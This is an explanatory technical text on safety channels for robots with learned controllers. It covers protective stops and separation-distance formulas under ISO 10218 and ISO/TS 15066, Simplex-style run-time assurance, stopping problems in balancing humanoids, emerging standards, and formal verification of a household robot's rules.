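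An independent safety channel is useful for a robot with learned components. The evidence for the protective stop does not depend on the neural network, so it remains valid when the manufacturer retrains the network.

Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose the protective stop misses one person in 10,000. A fleet of a thousand robots will have about one collision a day if each robot's planner steers at its owner ten times a day, but only about one in 300 days if each does so once a month.

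### From sensing to standstill

The protective stop measures the distance, compares it with a limit, cuts motor power and brakes to standstill. Setting the limit is the hardest part, because it has to take effect before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

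For the servant robot and a motionless obstacle at distance d, the safe set contains the speeds at which the stopping distance v·t + v²/(2a) is no greater than d. Solved for speed, the limit is

v_max = a·(√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

With the robot's reaction time of 0.1 s and deceleration of 2 m/s², the speed limit is 1 m/s at a distance of 0.35 m, 0.6 m/s at 0.15 m and 0.4 m/s at 0.08 m. The robot in the earlier example was therefore already outside the safe set when it first detected the leg at 0.30 m.

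Engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as here, and store it as a formula. For a machine with many joints, this may be impossible or may produce a set so cautious that the machine hardly moves. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre many times a second from the machine's present state and switch to it when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. This works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but it requires an accurate model, and the simulation's errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre. The later section "Proving properties of control and decision software" covers the proof that switching at the limit always keeps the machine safe.

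The designer also has to decide when the main controller gets control back. An unlatched channel returns it as soon as the danger seems to have passed, while a latched channel waits for a separate release condition, such as someone pressing a button. In a home, an owner who falls in front of the robot may drop below the laser beam. The path then looks clear, and an unlatched robot drives into her. A latched robot stays stopped, but it also does so after every harmless stop until someone releases it.

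### Machine tools and industrial robots

A press or a lathe often has a light curtain across its opening, a row of light beams between a transmitter and a receiver. When a hand interrupts a beam, a safety controller cuts power to stop the dangerous movement. This controller is separate from the one that runs the machining program, and it does not check whether the program is correct. Laser scanners and pressure-sensitive mats protect an area of floor in the same way.

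If a light curtain's transmitter fails, the receiver gets no light, just as when a hand blocks the opening, and the machine stops. The servant robot's sensor lacks this protection. It relies on reflected light and can register missing light as empty space, so a black skirt, which reflects little light, is dangerous. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* similarly notes that a device's operating principle often rules it out as a safety component, although technical progress may qualify it years later.

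The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, received its first major revision since 2011 in early 2025. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the revision took nearly eight years and replaced implied requirements with explicit ones. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two editions chapter by chapter in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition defines more separate safety functions and specifies each one's trigger and intended result. Monitored speed requires that the robot not exceed a set limit. In monitored standstill, the safety controller checks that the robot does not move while its motors remain powered. Other functions limit the stopping time and stopping distance, or prevent an unintended restart.

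The 2011 edition generally required PL d for all robots. The 2025 edition keeps PL d, or SIL 2, for most, but allows PL b, or SIL 1, for a new Class I. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. The servant robot's base moves at four times that speed. The new edition also requires protection for the settings of safety functions, such as a checksum, a number calculated from the settings that changes when they do. A checksum would reveal that someone had altered the servant robot's protective distance after approval, but not that the approved distance was in the wrong unit from the start.

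The second part of the standard, which covers complete robot applications, absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The safety methods it describes include speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as a person approaches, and power and force limiting, in which contact is allowed but the robot must not press or strike too hard. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because the safety of a shared task depends on the whole application. For example, the servant robot's arm is much less dangerous when it carries an empty cup than when it carries boiling tea.

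ISO 10218 excludes consumer products for domestic use, so it does not apply to the servant robot. Its method for calculating a safe distance is still the natural place to start.

### The separation distance

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, quote the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

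S_p is the protective separation distance, at which the robot must begin to stop. Hartmann and colleagues report that the formulas for this distance are now in a binding annex of ISO 10218. If the system does not measure how fast a person is approaching, the specification uses 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. The table applies the formula to the servant robot at its top speed, with assumed allowances of 0.15 m for reach and 0.05 m for sensor error.

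| Term | Meaning | Servant robot |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.5 s) = 0.96 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before its brakes act | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.25 m |
| C | Distance a part of the body can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.15 m |
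| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0 m, because the sensor is on the robot |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.51 m |

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* groups the same terms by speed, which provides a check. The person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s during the 0.1 s of reaction time, covering 0.26 m, and at an average of 2.1 m/s during the 0.5 s of braking, covering 1.05 m. Adding the remaining 0.20 m again gives 1.51 m.

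Almost two thirds of this distance comes from the person's walking. A slower robot needs less time to brake, so the person also covers less ground before it stops. ISO/TS 15066 allows the system to recalculate the distance continuously from the actual speeds, which greatly reduces the distance required.

| Robot speed | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Reach and sensor error | Protective distance |
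|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 0.20 m | 1.51 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.56 m | 0.11 m | 0.20 m | 0.87 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.36 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m |

The result depends on the assumed reach and braking figures. The 0.15 m allowance for reach is optimistic for a sensor close to the floor, because a person who leans forward has her hands well ahead of her shins. Allowing 0.70 m for an outstretched arm raises the protective distance at top speed to 2.06 m. The braking figure assumes that the wheels grip. If spilled milk halves the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 1 s and 0.50 m to brake, and the protective distance grows to 2.56 m with the original allowance for reach.

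The formula also covers only one kind of accident. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* explains that the formula is meant to ensure the robot stops before an approaching person can touch it. The owner can still walk into a stopped robot or trip over it in the dark.

A robot that always stopped 1.51 m from its owner could not hand her a drink, so it has to slow down as it approaches and limit its power and force over the last half metre. ISO 10218 now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, which cover 29 regions of the body. There are separate limits for a blow, where the body part can recoil, and a squeeze, where it is trapped. But the standard is for workplaces, and a push that an adult worker barely notices might knock over a frail person.

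### Simplex and run-time assurance in aircraft

The backup for the machines described so far is to stop. Control engineers also wanted backups that could continue the job. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for upgrading control software while a system is running. An experimental controller runs the system while a proven one stands ready. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the proven controller before the experimental one can bring the system to a state from which it cannot recover. Many variants have followed, including the one described in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021).

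Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two uses of a backup controller. A recovery controller performs one emergency manoeuvre and returns control as soon as possible. A reversionary controller takes over the rest of the task, usually less efficiently. If the servant robot had a reversionary controller, it might return slowly to its charging station along a fixed route.

ASTM International published a standard for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that the approach is attractive in aviation because some complex functions cannot meet the assurance level that certification requires, so the safety argument has to rest on the components around them.

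An independent monitor works only if the designer draws the boundary between it and the complex function in the right place. If the monitor depends on data that the complex function has processed, that processing needs the same level of assurance as the monitor. For example, if the servant robot's protective stop took the owner's position from the camera network, the network would have to meet the standard set for the stop, and the stop would no longer be independent.

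The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is an example of the method in use. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, less than two years after the system entered service, in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

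An automatic ground collision avoidance system continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began recovering now. It compares this path with a digital terrain map and takes over when the path would enter a safety buffer around the terrain. On the F-16 it has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers could verify this manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognised it from their training. The main controller was a human pilot, but the system would have worked the same way with a neural network flying the aircraft.

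The developers required Auto GCAS first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers guard against this by checking that each component still sends its regular signal and that its data are within a reasonable range.

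The servant robot's protective stop can also do harm by spilling hot tea on the owner's hand. When the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the surface of the tea tilts by about 11.5°, which raises it by about 0.8 cm at the front edge of a cup 8 cm wide. The tea will slosh higher than this because the braking starts suddenly. Braking half as hard would reduce the slosh but increase the protective distance to 2.56 m, the same as on the wet floor. A lid on the cup would be better. The later section "When stopping is not safe" discusses other backups for robots that have no safe standstill.

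### Channels around learned controllers

Run-time assurance can also protect a robot while it learns. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, and some errors could damage the robot or hurt someone. The monitor, called a "shield" in this field, replaces dangerous actions during training. The usual alternative is to penalise such actions in the program's score, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety in operation.

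The Robotarium is a laboratory with a swarm of small wheeled robots that outside users program over the internet. The staff cannot verify every program, so they treat each one as a black box and filter its commands. At every step, the filter calculates the command closest to the user's that still avoids a collision. The robots therefore change course smoothly instead of braking at full strength. The filter needs more computation than a simple switch, and more software that the engineers have to verify. It suits a laboratory where the size of the arena and the number of robots are known.

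*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) applies a related design to heavy mobile machines like those used in mines and on construction sites. A deep neural network shares control of a wheeled machine with a robust adaptive controller, which keeps the machine stable despite disturbances and faults. Two safety layers with different levels of authority supervise both controllers. In such an arrangement, one layer can switch from the network to the robust controller, while the other can shut the machine down. The test machine, about 2 m by 4 m, followed circular and S-shaped paths.

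Heydari Shahna wants such designs to align with ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and artificial intelligence. He argues that industry will need more than demonstrations of robots playing ping-pong. The guarantees in his thesis cover stability and predefined performance, which matter a great deal in a machine of this size. But a machine that follows its path accurately can still hit a person standing in the way, so it would also need a channel that detects people.

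Some researchers put learned components into the safety channel too. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people in a shared workspace, so that the robot can move at the highest permitted speed. This may make the robot more productive, but it weakens the original argument for a separate channel, which was to avoid having to verify a neural network, because people's safety now depends on one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) belongs to a line of work that includes Perception Simplex, which aims to provide verifiable collision avoidance even when the main obstacle detection fails. This approach seems sounder for a servant robot, because the channel can stop the robot without identifying the object in front of it.

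### Hazards that the channel misses

The channel can act only on a hazard that its sensors register, so it still misses the black skirt and the arm below the laser beam. It also needs a limit that it can calculate. The protective stop does not detect the heat of scalding tea, but the designer could add a cheap thermometer to the gripper and prevent the arm from lifting any cup hotter than a set temperature. Such limits would not stop the robot from bringing the wrong medicine. It could keep its distance, move slowly and hold the box gently, with every physical quantity within its limit, and still give the owner pills that could kill her.

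A barcode reader could compare the box with a list of prescriptions. But the list may be out of date, the box may contain other pills, and the owner may already have taken today's dose. Each further check makes the channel more complicated, until it is as hard to verify as the planner. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* makes the general objection that if the decision to switch involves uncertainty, the switching logic may itself be a complex function, perhaps even a learned one, and the safety argument is then at least as difficult as it would have been without the channel. For a first product, the manufacturer might do better to exclude medicines from the robot's tasks.

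*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on cars. Existing run-time filters mainly check for collisions, departures from the drivable area and unsafe local manoeuvres. The paper instead examines whether a high-level command still allows the car to complete its mission, for instance by reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted regions and staying within its remaining budget. This extends the method to planning mistakes, but only those for which someone has written a condition that a computer can check.

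Finally, the channel must have enough time to act. Suppose the owner walks through a doorway at 1.6 m/s and the sensor first detects her 0.80 m ahead of the robot. If the robot was at top speed, it is still moving at about 0.54 m/s when they meet. It was outside the safe set before the sensor could detect her. The designer can limit the robot's speed wherever someone could appear suddenly. With the usual 0.20 m allowance for reach and sensor error, the limit at this doorway would be about 0.43 m/s. The channel then has to detect doorways or rely on a map, which must also be verified.

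### Needless stops

People may switch off a safety channel that stops the robot too often. In a study during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable the system. The developers therefore needed to know when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From their responses, the developers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. An automatic recovery that starts after this limit does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

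The acceptable balance between missed detections and false alarms depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with a lift, where the doors must almost never fail to detect a person and an unnecessary reopening does little harm. The balance is harder to strike for the servant robot, because it must detect people very reliably, but its owner also depends on it for drinks and may lose patience if it keeps stopping.

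If the robot applied the protective distance of 1.51 m to every object, it would often stop needlessly. A corridor 1 m wide has walls within half a metre on both sides, and a laser sensor cannot easily tell a chair leg from a human leg. Factories have the same problem to a lesser extent. Himmelsbach and colleagues observe that most monitoring systems treat a passing transport vehicle as if it were a person, so the robot slows down unnecessarily.

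Designers can reduce these stops without weakening the protection much by monitoring mainly the area the robot is about to enter and by making the robot slow down early so that it seldom has to stop. Himmelsbach and colleagues cite experiments in which safety zones that changed with the speeds of the robot and the worker shortened a sorting task by 10%. They also mention a design that combines distance monitoring with force limits, so that the robot stops completely only on contact.

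They propose a shorter stopping distance for objects that are not human. In their tests, thermal cameras detected a person up to 4 m away. However, clothing weakens the heat signal, and a person asleep under a blanket might look no warmer than the sofa. A false alarm in an ordinary channel only stops the robot, but if this system misclassifies a person as furniture, it shortens the distance that protects her. The servant robot could use the thermal image more safely by slowing down for warm objects and keeping the full stopping distance for all others.

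Auto GCAS also has an off switch and a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, and both helped pilots accept it. The off switch suits a trained pilot, who can still fly the aircraft. For the servant robot's owner, a slow mode would be better, because at 0.25 m/s the robot needs only 0.60 m and can pass through most rooms without stopping. The manufacturer should also expect someone to put tape over the sensor. A sensor that checks its own window for dirt will detect the tape and keep the robot stopped.

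## When stopping is not safe

A robot that balances on two legs, or holds a person in its arms, may injure someone if its power is cut. Most machine-tool safety relies on machines becoming harmless soon after they lose power. This holds for the servant robot, which can stay stopped all night with a flat battery because its base stands on its wheels without power and springs hold its brakes closed.

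### Stop categories and safe torque off

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping. Electronic motor drives have a built-in function for each.

| Stop category | What the machine does | Drive function | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts motor power at once, then coasts or stops on mechanical brakes | Safe torque off | The servant robot's protective stop |
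| 1 | Uses the motors to slow down, then cuts their power | Safe stop 1 | A lathe with a heavy spindle |
| 2 | Uses the motors to slow down, then keeps them powered at standstill | Safe stop 2 | A robot arm waiting for the next part |

An electronic drive turns a motor by switching transistors in a repeating sequence, which makes the motor's magnetic field rotate. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate paths, so the motor can no longer produce torque. A single transistor that fails and stays on cannot keep the motor turning, because rotation requires the whole sequence. The drive remains connected to the mains, so an electrician still needs a main switch.

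Removing power works for a lathe because the motor supplies the cutting force. If the spindle would coast for a long time, a Category 1 stop brakes it before removing power. When a robot arm bolted to the floor loses power, springs close the brakes in its joints. A broken cable or crashed computer can put either machine in the same safe state as a deliberate stop, and the machine then needs neither energy nor software to stay there. An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power could start again.

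### Machines that need power to stay safe

A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. If it topples like a rigid pole 1.3 m tall, its head hits the floor at about 6 m/s, six times the servant robot's top speed.

Even with power, a humanoid cannot always stop immediately. To come to rest, it has to place a foot near its capture point, which in a simple model lies v·√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass. Here v is the robot's speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 0.5 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.7 m up, the capture point is 13 cm ahead. If the stop signal arrives while that foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step.

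Wheeled robots can have the same problem. A servant robot that balanced on two wheels would tip over if its protective stop cut the power. To brake, it would first have to speed up slightly, so that its wheels moved ahead of its centre of mass and it could lean back.

Suppose instead that a robot arm is lifting the owner out of bed. Without joint brakes, a Category 0 stop drops her. If the brakes take 0.1 s to grip, she can fall up to about 5 cm, and she then hangs in the air until someone frees her. It would be better to lower her back onto the bed. This takes little energy, because gravity pulls her down, but it needs a brake that can release gradually and a controller that still works.

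A robot that carries a passenger may leave her in danger by stopping, even if the stop itself does not hurt her. If it stops in a doorway during a fire, it blocks her way out, and if it stops halfway across a road, cars may hit her. To finish crossing a road 7 m wide at 1 m/s, the robot must be able to drive and steer for up to 7 s after a fault.

### The fail-passive gap in industrial humanoids

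In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (August 2026) observe that ISO 13849 and IEC 60204-1 assume machines are "fail-passive", meaning that they become safe by losing power. They call the lack of a certified alternative for balancing robots the "fail-passive gap".

To locate the gap, researchers built as much of a humanoid's safety function as possible from certified components. A Unitree G1 walks between two stations along a conveyor, where it picks up and drops a one-inch cube. The conveyor closes off most of the edge of the 3 m by 1.5 m workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side.

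When someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop command by radio. The controller uses PROFIsafe, a protocol with sequence numbers, checksums and a time limit, so safety does not depend on a perfect radio link. A software controller on the robot's computer receives the command and signals the walking software to stop the robot and keep it standing in balance. The robot also stops if the messages cease. It stays stopped until a person acknowledges the event at a control panel. The robot can also stop for obstacles that its laser scanner detects, but the safety argument excludes this function because nobody has established its reliability.

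For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite Siemens's calculation for a conventional emergency stop. Detecting the demand contributes 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, the safety controller and its modules 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the final reaction 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ is well within PL e. In the final reaction, two contactors (electrically operated switches), each monitored for faults, cut the motor power.

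In the humanoid, a radio link, the software controller and the walking software replace the contactors. This chain has no established failure rate or diagnostic coverage, and the robot's computer is not safety-rated hardware. The humanoid therefore lacks a certifiable way to go from walking to a balanced stand and stay there. Ding and colleagues do not claim PL e for their system, and they still have to calculate failure rates even for the sensors and safety controller they installed.

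The robot's response has been tentatively compared to a Category 1 stop. But while the motors stay powered to hold the robot up, it looks more like a Category 2 stop, which the standard does not allow for an emergency stop.

The team also added up how long a stop takes.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Configured |
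| Safety controller completes its cycle | 15 to 40 ms | Measured |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Measured; limit configured |
| Robot's computer processes the message | 5 to 20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 0.3 to 1.0 s | Measured |

The worst-case total of about 1.1 s includes the 39 ms measured for the radio. But the system allows up to 192 ms of radio silence before it stops the robot, which raises the total to about 1.27 s. ISO 13855, which governs the placement of light curtains, multiplies the total stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A person could therefore cover about 1.8 m in 1.1 s, or 2.0 m in 1.27 s. If the robot can walk up to the open side of its workspace, the light curtain has to stand at least that far outside it, with a further allowance for reaching through the beams. This distance depends on uncertified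 software, because the longest part of the stop does.

The reported stopping trials tested loss of communication. While the robot was moving, the team switched off the radio access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable or halted the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 s and did not fall. This shows that the arrangement can work, but it is weak evidence of reliability. Even if the robot fell in 22% of such stops, it would complete 12 in a row without falling about 5% of the time. Ding and colleagues leave reliability, needless stops and stopping distance at different speeds to a follow-up study.

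The balance problem also affects how hard the robot may brake. Harder braking always shortens the servant robot's stopping distance as long as the wheels grip, but a humanoid that stops too abruptly can lose its balance and fall on the person it was meant to protect. Until a certified solution exists, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting walking speed and treating any failure of the balancing software as a fall, for which the cell needs physical protection.

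### Predicting whether a humanoid can still stop

The balancing software may succeed from one posture and fail from another. A monitor could warn of a likely failure before anyone presses the button. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a neural network trained to do this. Three of its authors also worked on the August paper.

A state is "stoppable" if a fixed stopping program, started from that state, has a high enough probability of bringing the robot to a stable standing pose without a fall or a collision. These states form the robot's safe set, which the network has to learn because the robot's 29 joints make an exact calculation impractical. If the network's estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the monitor can trigger the stop while the robot can still complete it.

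The test robot was again a G1, which took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another place and released it. For the real-robot tests, the team recorded 40 runs. They loaded recorded states into a simulator, ran the stopping program from each and labelled the result safe or unsafe. Because most states are easy to classify, training draws more samples from the parts of each run where the network makes mistakes. The table gives the share of states that the monitor classified correctly.

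| Test | Stoppable states | Unstoppable states |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 7,339 training states chosen by the new method | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Simulation, 7,212 evenly spaced training states | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Simulation, 12,564 evenly spaced training states | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Simulation with unusually high floor friction | 91.5% | 74.7% |
| Simulation with the most cautious threshold tested | 62.1% | 99.4% |
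| Five new runs on the real robot | 70.0% | 94.1% |

The new method needs about 40% less data for nearly the same accuracy. But the monitor still approved 12% of the unstoppable states in the main simulation test and about 6% on the real robot. On a high-friction floor, it approved a quarter of these states, because the feet stop without slipping and the robot tips over their edges, a kind of fall that the training data did not cover. A more cautious threshold reduces these errors, but at the strictest setting the monitor would stop the robot needlessly in 38% of the stoppable states.

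The figures are also less about falling than the title suggests, because most unsafe stops in this task occurred when the robot was standing still and its upper body struck something on the way to the final pose. The labels for the real robot's recorded states came from simulated stops, so any error in the simulator's model of the floor or the motors affects the labels.

Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% on unstoppable states satisfies SIL 2. However, SIL 2 allows up to one failure per 100 demands only for functions that are rarely needed. This monitor runs continuously, so the limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose the robot enters an unstoppable state ten times an hour and the monitor misses 0.6% of them, or 0.06 per hour. To stay within SIL 2, no more than one in 60,000 of those misses could lead to a dangerous failure.

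A SIL also requires evidence about the hardware and the development process, which an accuracy score does not provide. The training covered one task in a known environment with one stopping program, and a change to any of these could make the test results invalid. The August paper takes a more cautious view, which seems better. It accepts that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk, but not that it provides a certifiable failure rate or diagnostic coverage. A manufacturer can use the monitor to make failed stops rarer, as long as the safety calculation does not depend on it.

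### Continuing to a runway or a roadside

Aircraft designers have never been able to rely on stopping, so their critical systems are fail-operational, meaning that they keep performing the necessary function after a fault. In automatic landing, a fail-operational system completes the landing with its remaining channels. A fail-passive system disconnects after a fault without disturbing the flight path, so that the pilots can take over. A fail-operational system needs more equipment than a fail-passive one, typically three autopilots that vote or two self-checking pairs.

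The aeroplane also has to keep flying long enough to reach a runway. Regulators approve many twin-engined airliners for routes up to 180 minutes from an airport at single-engine speed, so over an ocean the safe state may be three hours away. The airline has to load enough fuel for the diversion, and fire suppression in the cargo hold has to last for the diversion plus 15 minutes. Every system needed to reach the safe state has to keep working after the first fault.

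An automated car has an easier task because it only needs to reach a minimal-risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. Sun and colleagues give pulling over to the roadside as an example. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car normally gives the driver at least 10 s to take over before it starts to stop by itself, and then brakes at no more than 4 m/s². Braking from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 9 s and 163 m.

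Steering, brakes, power supply and enough of the sensors must therefore keep working for about 20 s, or longer if the car has to find a hard shoulder. A small second battery can supply the energy. Duplicate steering and braking equipment costs more, as does a second set of sensors. Designing the car to stop in its lane instead saves money, but other vehicles may then run into it. However, moving to the roadside can be worse than stopping in the lane, as it was when the robotaxi described earlier dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

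A humanoid can stop in about a second, but then has to keep balancing until someone arrives. If standing takes 200 W, ten minutes of it uses 33 Wh. Sitting down on the floor in 10 s would use about 0.6 Wh, and the robot could then cut its own power. This would be a true Category 1 stop, and the robot would need no energy or software to stay seated. Sitting down would still require working legs and a clear floor. Duplicating the leg motors would protect against the failure of one, but would make the legs heavier and a fall more dangerous.

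Four wheels and a low centre of mass are the cheaper solution for the servant robot. A manufacturer that chooses legs so the robot can climb stairs must also make it fail-operational, which a wheeled base does not need to be.

### ISO 25785-1 for robots that balance

No published international safety standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial workplaces.

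The planned standard ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. Its scope includes any ground robot, on two legs, four legs or wheels, that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not cover robots that people ride or wear, robots steered entirely by an operator, or hazardous loads such as acids and molten metal. A second part will cover the integration of these robots into complete applications.

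The standard would therefore not cover a balancing servant robot in a private home or a robot that carries a passenger. ISO refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots.

ISO registered ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft in May 2026 (ISO, 2026). The committee then began consultation on the draft, which is the latest recorded stage. The text still has to become a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and then pass a final vote. Its requirements can change until then, so manufacturers cannot yet certify a humanoid against them.

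Carole Franklin of A3, a US automation trade association, told an industry conference that the project aims for publication around May 2028, ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026. The 36-month schedule began when the project was approved in May 2025, and Franklin called that schedule fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part.

European standards bodies began adopting the text in January 2026. The Serbian institute ISS (2026) links the European version to the EU's Machinery Regulation but does not mark it as harmonised. Until the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, following it will not give a manufacturer a legal presumption that its robot meets the regulation.

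China is planning mandatory standards for humanoids. According to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), the industry ministry announced on 2 December that it would invite comments on nine proposed projects, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety. The week-long consultation that followed was about whether to start these projects, so binding Chinese rules on what a humanoid must do when it loses power are also still some way off.

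## Proving properties of control and decision software

The Siemens humanoid stayed upright in all 12 of its stopping trials, but it might later have to stop in a posture that the trials did not cover. Formal verification instead uses mathematical proof to show that a model or program satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that tests and simulations can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain. They add that a proof can rule out errors in the model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

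### Model checking, theorem proving and reachability analysis

Model checking needs a model with a finite number of states and a property to check. A state records the value of every variable at one moment, such as "arm folded, wheels turning, doorbell silent". Engineers write the property in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The model checker then follows every possible transition from every state the model can reach. It reports whether the property holds and, if it fails, can print a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks the property.

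Suppose the servant robot must never turn its wheels while its arm is extended. A counterexample might look like this:

| Step | Arm | Wheels | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folded | Turning | The robot brings a drink to the sofa |
| 2 | Extended | Stopped | It holds out the cup |
| 3 | Extended | Turning | The doorbell rings, and the doorbell rule sends the robot to the door |

An engineer can see at once that the doorbell rule does not check the arm. A test would reveal this only if someone rang the bell during the few seconds when the robot was handing over the cup.

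Theorem proving works with formulas instead of individual states, so it can cover infinitely many positions and speeds. The engineer describes the machine and the property in a formal language, and the software builds a proof and checks every step. The engineer usually has to supply an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true whatever the machine does. If the proof fails, the engineer gets a formula that the software could not prove, which may point to a missing assumption but is harder to read than a list of states.

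Reachability analysis calculates all the states a machine could reach from a range of starting states. Suppose the servant robot is 0.9 to 1.0 m from a wall and moving towards it at 0.9 to 1.0 m/s. It takes up to 0.1 s to react and brakes at 1.8 to 2.2 m/s², so it travels between 0.18 and 0.38 m and stops between 0.52 and 0.82 m from the wall. For more complicated machines, the software cannot calculate the exact set of states and uses a somewhat larger one. If even the larger set stays clear of the wall, the robot is safe. If it touches the wall, the robot may really be able to hit it, or the set may be too large, and the engineer has to calculate more finely. Luckcuck and colleagues list a study that applied this method to two automated cars facing a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road.

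### From household rules to a checkable model

The closest real counterpart to the servant robot is the Care-O-bot, a commercially available robot butler with an arm, a tray and a synthetic voice. Researchers used it in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a suburban house near Hatfield. The house has more than 50 sensors, which detect, for example, whether the fridge door is open or someone is sitting on the sofa.

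A database of 31 default rules determines the robot's high-level decisions. Each rule has a condition and a list of actions. For example, if the tray is raised and empty, the robot turns its light yellow to show that it is moving, lowers the tray, turns the light white and records the tray's new position.

In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) turned these rules into a model. They rewrote the database queries as plain if-then rules and translated those into Brahms, a language NASA has used to model teams of astronauts and robots. A program then converted the Brahms model into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker.

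The rules respond to a person and a house, so the model must include both. It covers noon to 9 pm. The person may watch television, go to the kitchen or living room, or send the robot to either room, and needs medicine at 5 pm. Webster and colleagues checked four properties of this model, then made the simulated person more realistic in three stages and checked the properties again at each stage. In the first stage, the person repeated a log of activities from experiments in the house. In the second, the person chose freely among the logged activities. In the third, activities could overlap, because people often do two things at once.

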